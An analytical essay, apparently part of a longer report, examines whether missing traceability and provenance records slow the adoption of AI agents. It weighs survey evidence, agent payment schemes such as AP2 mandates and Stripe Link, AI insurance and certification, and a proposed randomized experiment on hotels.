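In McKinsey's mid-2025 survey of 1,993 people, 23% said their companies were scaling up agents and 39% said they were experimenting. The 23% includes companies scaling agents anywhere in the business, and no more than 10% of respondents reported scaling in any single function, such as marketing or IT. PwC's 79% comes from about 300 American executives, and "adopting" could mean a single trial. Hu and colleagues cite a Deloitte study for the bottleneck, but its title says agents are "scaling faster than their guardrails", which suggests that weak guardrails haven't stopped companies from scaling them.

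Two software companies have asked more directly about records in surveys. Gravitee, which ran the survey on shared keys mentioned earlier, sells software for managing such connections. In late 2025, LangChain, which sells software for tracing agents, surveyed about 1,300 people, most of whom build agents.

| Survey | Finding | Why to be careful |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, 2025 | 62% at least experimenting with agents | Counts the smallest experiment |
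| PwC, 2025 | 79% already adopting agents | Small sample of US executives |
| Gravitee, 2026 | 14.4% put all their agents into service with full security approval | Gravitee sells a remedy |
| LangChain, 2025 | 57% have agents in production, and 62% trace individual steps | Many respondents probably use LangChain's products |

Gravitee's sales may benefit if companies look careless, so its survey may understate the share of organisations that had full approval for all their agents. But even if the true share is three times as high as reported, more than half of the organisations deployed at least some agents without full approval. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that missing controls stop deployment.

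The LangChain survey is the best evidence that a lack of traceability has held back the use of agents. Among respondents with agents in production, 71.5% could trace individual steps. The figure for all respondents was 62%, which implies about 49% for those without agents in production. Companies that trace their agents are therefore more likely to have them in production. But deployment may lead to tracing, because a team with an agent in service needs to find bugs. More than a quarter of respondents with agents in production managed without detailed traces.

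The obstacles people report also depend on the options a survey gives them. In McKinsey's 2026 survey on trust in AI, which Hu and colleagues cite for the trust deficit, nearly two-thirds of respondents chose security and risk concerns as a barrier to scaling agents fully. An executive who worries that a hijacked agent could leak customer data would choose that answer, and so would one who worries about not knowing whom to blame afterwards. Provenance would solve only the second problem. LangChain's respondents were closer to the engineering, and about a third named the quality of agents' work as their biggest barrier, making it the most common answer.

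PwC's results suggest that authority over money is a special case. The executives it surveyed were about half as likely to trust agents with financial transactions (20%) as with data analysis (38%). Yet within eighteen months, consumers were spending so much through Muse that Stripe had to raise its limits. Executives and consumers have different amounts to lose, but the contrast is a good reason to look at what people do with agents as well as what they say in surveys.

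### How Muse pays

If traceability helps agents spread, someone should be willing to pay for it even where the law doesn't require it. Payment companies are the obvious place to look, because they lose money when they can't tell a real purchase from a fraudulent one.

Muse pays through Link, a digital wallet from Stripe. A purchase works roughly like this:

1. The user connects her Link account to Muse.
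2. When Muse wants to buy something, it sends a spending request, and she approves or rejects it.
3. At the more than one million businesses that accept Link, the wallet pays with her saved method.
4. At other businesses, Link issues a virtual card that works once and only for the approved purchase.

The agent never sees the user's real card number, according to Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay*. The single-use card also works as a simple record because it connects one payment to one approval. But the shop may see only an ordinary card, with no sign that an agent is using it, which helps Muse buy from shops that have never heard of it.

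Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes similar controls, such as spending limits and payment tokens restricted to one seller, for companies that build their own agents.

Muse users also get Link's purchase protections. The Paypers' *Meta launches personal AI agent with Stripe powered checkout* lists cover for lost or damaged items, refunds when a price drops, free returns and a return guarantee on eligible purchases. Meta says Muse is the first AI agent to have this cover. A shopper who gets her money back doesn't need to know which agent made the mistake. For small purchases, such protections may increase adoption more than an excellent audit trail would, but the company providing them still needs enough records to catch people who abuse them.

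### Signed payment mandates

A more ambitious approach turns the user's permission into a signed document that every party to the payment can check. Google published its Agent Payments Protocol, known as AP2, in September 2025 with more than 60 partner organisations. It calls these documents mandates. In the original design, a purchase with the traveller present would go like this:

1. She asks her assistant for a cheap flight, and it finds one at the agency.
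2. The agency signs a description of the exact purchase, including the price and the refund terms. This commits the agency to the offer.
3. Her phone shows her the description. She approves it with a fingerprint or PIN, and the phone signs it. This is the cart mandate.
4. Her assistant sends a payment mandate to the card network and her bank, which tells them that an agent was involved and whether she was present.
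5. The bank approves or refuses the payment, and the parties keep their signed copies.

If she won't be there when the assistant buys, she signs an intent mandate in advance, for example "economy to Lisbon, at most 200 euros, before Friday". The assistant can then buy any ticket that fits. An agency that isn't sure whether a ticket fits can ask her to confirm it.

Mastercard's Agent Pay requires operators to register and verify an agent before it can pay. Mastercard then issues a token, a substitute card number tied to that agent and that cardholder. Visa's system is similar. The cardholder confirms her instructions with a passkey (a login key stored on her device), and Visa checks the purchase against them when the agent asks to pay. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol also lets the agent sign its web requests, so a shop can recognise an approved agent before it reaches the checkout. In March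 2026 Mastercard and Google published Verifiable Intent, a shared format that links the cardholder, her instructions and the result.

In a dispute, a mandate is strong evidence about some complaints and useless for others:

| The traveller's complaint | What the mandate establishes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| "I never approved this ticket" | Whether her phone signed for it | Whether someone else used the phone or tricked her |
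| "I allowed 200 euros for economy, and it bought business class for 640" | The purchase broke her signed limits | Which company has to repay her |
| "It bought a non-refundable seat for 199 euros from a reseller I don't trust" | The purchase was within her limits | Whether an attacker had hijacked the assistant |
| "The airline cancelled my flight" | What she bought | Everything else, which ordinary refund rules decide |

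A signed mandate would help the traveller show what limit she set, but it wouldn't determine who bears the loss. In the United States, a credit-card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of her card. But a charge doesn't count as unauthorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority from her. The traveller gave her assistant some authority, so a bank could argue that the 640-euro charge was authorised even though it exceeded her limit. Courts have yet to settle how this test applies to agents.

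Mandates mainly appeal to sellers, because a shop often loses when a customer denies making a purchase. A cart mandate lets the shop show that the customer approved that exact purchase. The party that pays to check the signature therefore also benefits from it, which was one of the conditions for tracking to succeed in retail. Customers have less reason to want a mandate, since it may be used against them.

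So far, there is little evidence that payment systems for agents are heavily used. Visa announced in December 2025 that it and its partners had completed hundreds of purchases by agents, which is the scale of a trial. Stripe designed its wallet for agents to work with ordinary cards because, it wrote at launch, payment protocols for machines were "still gaining adoption". Google's list of partners shows how many companies want a say in the standard, but not how many purchases use mandates or how many disputes mandates have settled.

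Meta's plans provide some support for the narrower claim about strangers. It is working with Shopify, Walmart and others on a Personal Agent Protocol, which would define how a consumer's agent deals securely with a business's agent, so it evidently expects a standard to help. But Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that adoption would probably be uneven because some businesses are wary of giving up their relationship with customers. She expected more to join once agents had shown they could operate safely. A business worried about losing that relationship might refuse even a perfectly identified agent. Amazon, which earned $68 billion from advertising last year according to TechSpot, has more to lose than most.

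### Certification and insurance

Insurance might also lead companies to pay for records voluntarily, because an insurer can't easily price the risk of future accidents without knowing what caused earlier ones.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in 2025, tries to link the two with a standard for agents called AIUC-1. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Among other things, a company has to log its system's actions and outputs so that someone can investigate incidents. Certification works in outline like this:

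1. The company shows an independent auditor its policies and technical controls.
2. Testers attack the agent, for example with prompt injections, and measure how often it fails.
3. The company fixes what they find and gets a certificate that lasts a year.
4. The testers repeat the technical tests at least every three months, because agents and attacks change.
5. An insurer can use the results when it decides whether to cover the agent and at what price.

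In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, announced that it had obtained insurance for them based on this certification. An operator did therefore gain something from a package that includes logs, but this doesn't show that the logs mattered. The insurer also had the results of thousands of simulated attacks, which are probably a better guide to future losses than the existence of a log.

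Other insurance for AI supports this suspicion. In 2025 the insurance start-up Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI system performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. An insurer needs repeated measurements of accuracy to price such a policy and settle claims, but it doesn't need to know who delegated what to whom.

Some insurers are avoiding the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude losses caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion. Such exclusions apply even to operators with flawless logs. They could still create demand for traceability if they push operators towards specialist insurers that ask for logs, but they could also leave operators uninsured.

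Erik P writes in *Response to Consultation* that without a standard way to verify who authorised an agent's action, companies can't get insurance or approval from their own risk departments. He submitted the response to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. He proposes a checkpoint that refuses any important action without a valid credential and issues a signed receipt for each action it allows or denies. He compares this to a cash machine, where a withdrawal from another bank's account goes through only after several independent checks.

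The comparison is good, since cash machines did depend on banks trusting each other's records. But he gives no example of an insurer that refused cover for lack of records, and he has filed provisional patent applications for this kind of technology. He also complains that companies skip security controls because the controls slow deployment. If companies can deploy without these controls, the lack of them isn't stopping deployment.

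### A study that could settle it

No published study appears to separate the effect of traceability on deployment from the effects of reliability, security and price. The figures for Muse have no comparison group, and the surveys record opinions or correlations. The EU's logging duties won't make that effect easy to isolate either, because duties on human oversight and accuracy take effect on the same day.

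An experiment could do better. Suppose a travel platform recruits 1,920 small hotels that have never dealt with a particular booking agent. Every hotel gets requests from the same agent, with the same model, error rate and commission, so differences in reliability and price can't explain the results. The platform randomly assigns the hotels to four groups:

- no records and no guarantee;
- a verified identity for the operator, with a shared log that the hotel can consult;
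- a guarantee that the platform will cover any loss the agent causes, without the records;
- both the records and the guarantee.

The researchers would mainly measure the share of hotels that still accept the agent's bookings after six months. They would also record how many bookings staff check by hand, the largest booking each hotel allows, and how many disputes arise and how they end. The guarantee matters because hotels may want compensation rather than information.

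The required number of hotels depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. For a standard test with an 80% chance of finding a real effect, each side of a comparison needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the share of hotels that accept the agent without records and p₂ is the share that accept it with them. If those shares are 30% and 36%, n is about 960. Half of the 1,920 hotels get records and half don't, so there are just enough.

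Suppose the results came out like this (the numbers are invented):

| | No records | Records |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 30% | 36% |
| Guarantee | 45% | 46% |

The strict claim would be false, because 30% of hotels accepted the agent with neither records nor a guarantee. Records would help a little when hotels had no other protection, but hardly at all when someone else covered their losses. If instead almost no hotels accepted the agent without records and most accepted it with them, whether or not there was a guarantee, the strict claim would be true for dealings between these hotels and an unfamiliar agent. The researchers would need several times as many hotels to be confident that records matter less when there is a guarantee.

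A second round would have to give some hotels only the verified identity and others only the log, because the identity improves security before the booking by keeping impostors out, while the log helps only afterwards. The platform should also pay for the records at first and later charge some hotels the real cost, since a hotel may like a free log but not want to buy one.

The experiment could also overstate growth if hotels with records accept more agents and win bookings from nearby hotels. Basker and Simcoe found signs of the same problem with barcodes. Researchers could reduce it by assigning whole towns instead of single hotels, then checking whether total agent bookings in each town had risen, but they would need many more hotels.

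A company could run a similar test internally by giving half of its teams a ready-made tracing tool and observing which permissions managers grant to agents. This would be cheaper, and it would more directly test the bottleneck that Hu and colleagues describe, because the managers would be deciding how much authority to delegate. Managers in both groups should learn the agent's measured error rate before they decide. Otherwise the teams with traces would also know more about their agent's reliability, and the experiment would again confuse the two explanations.
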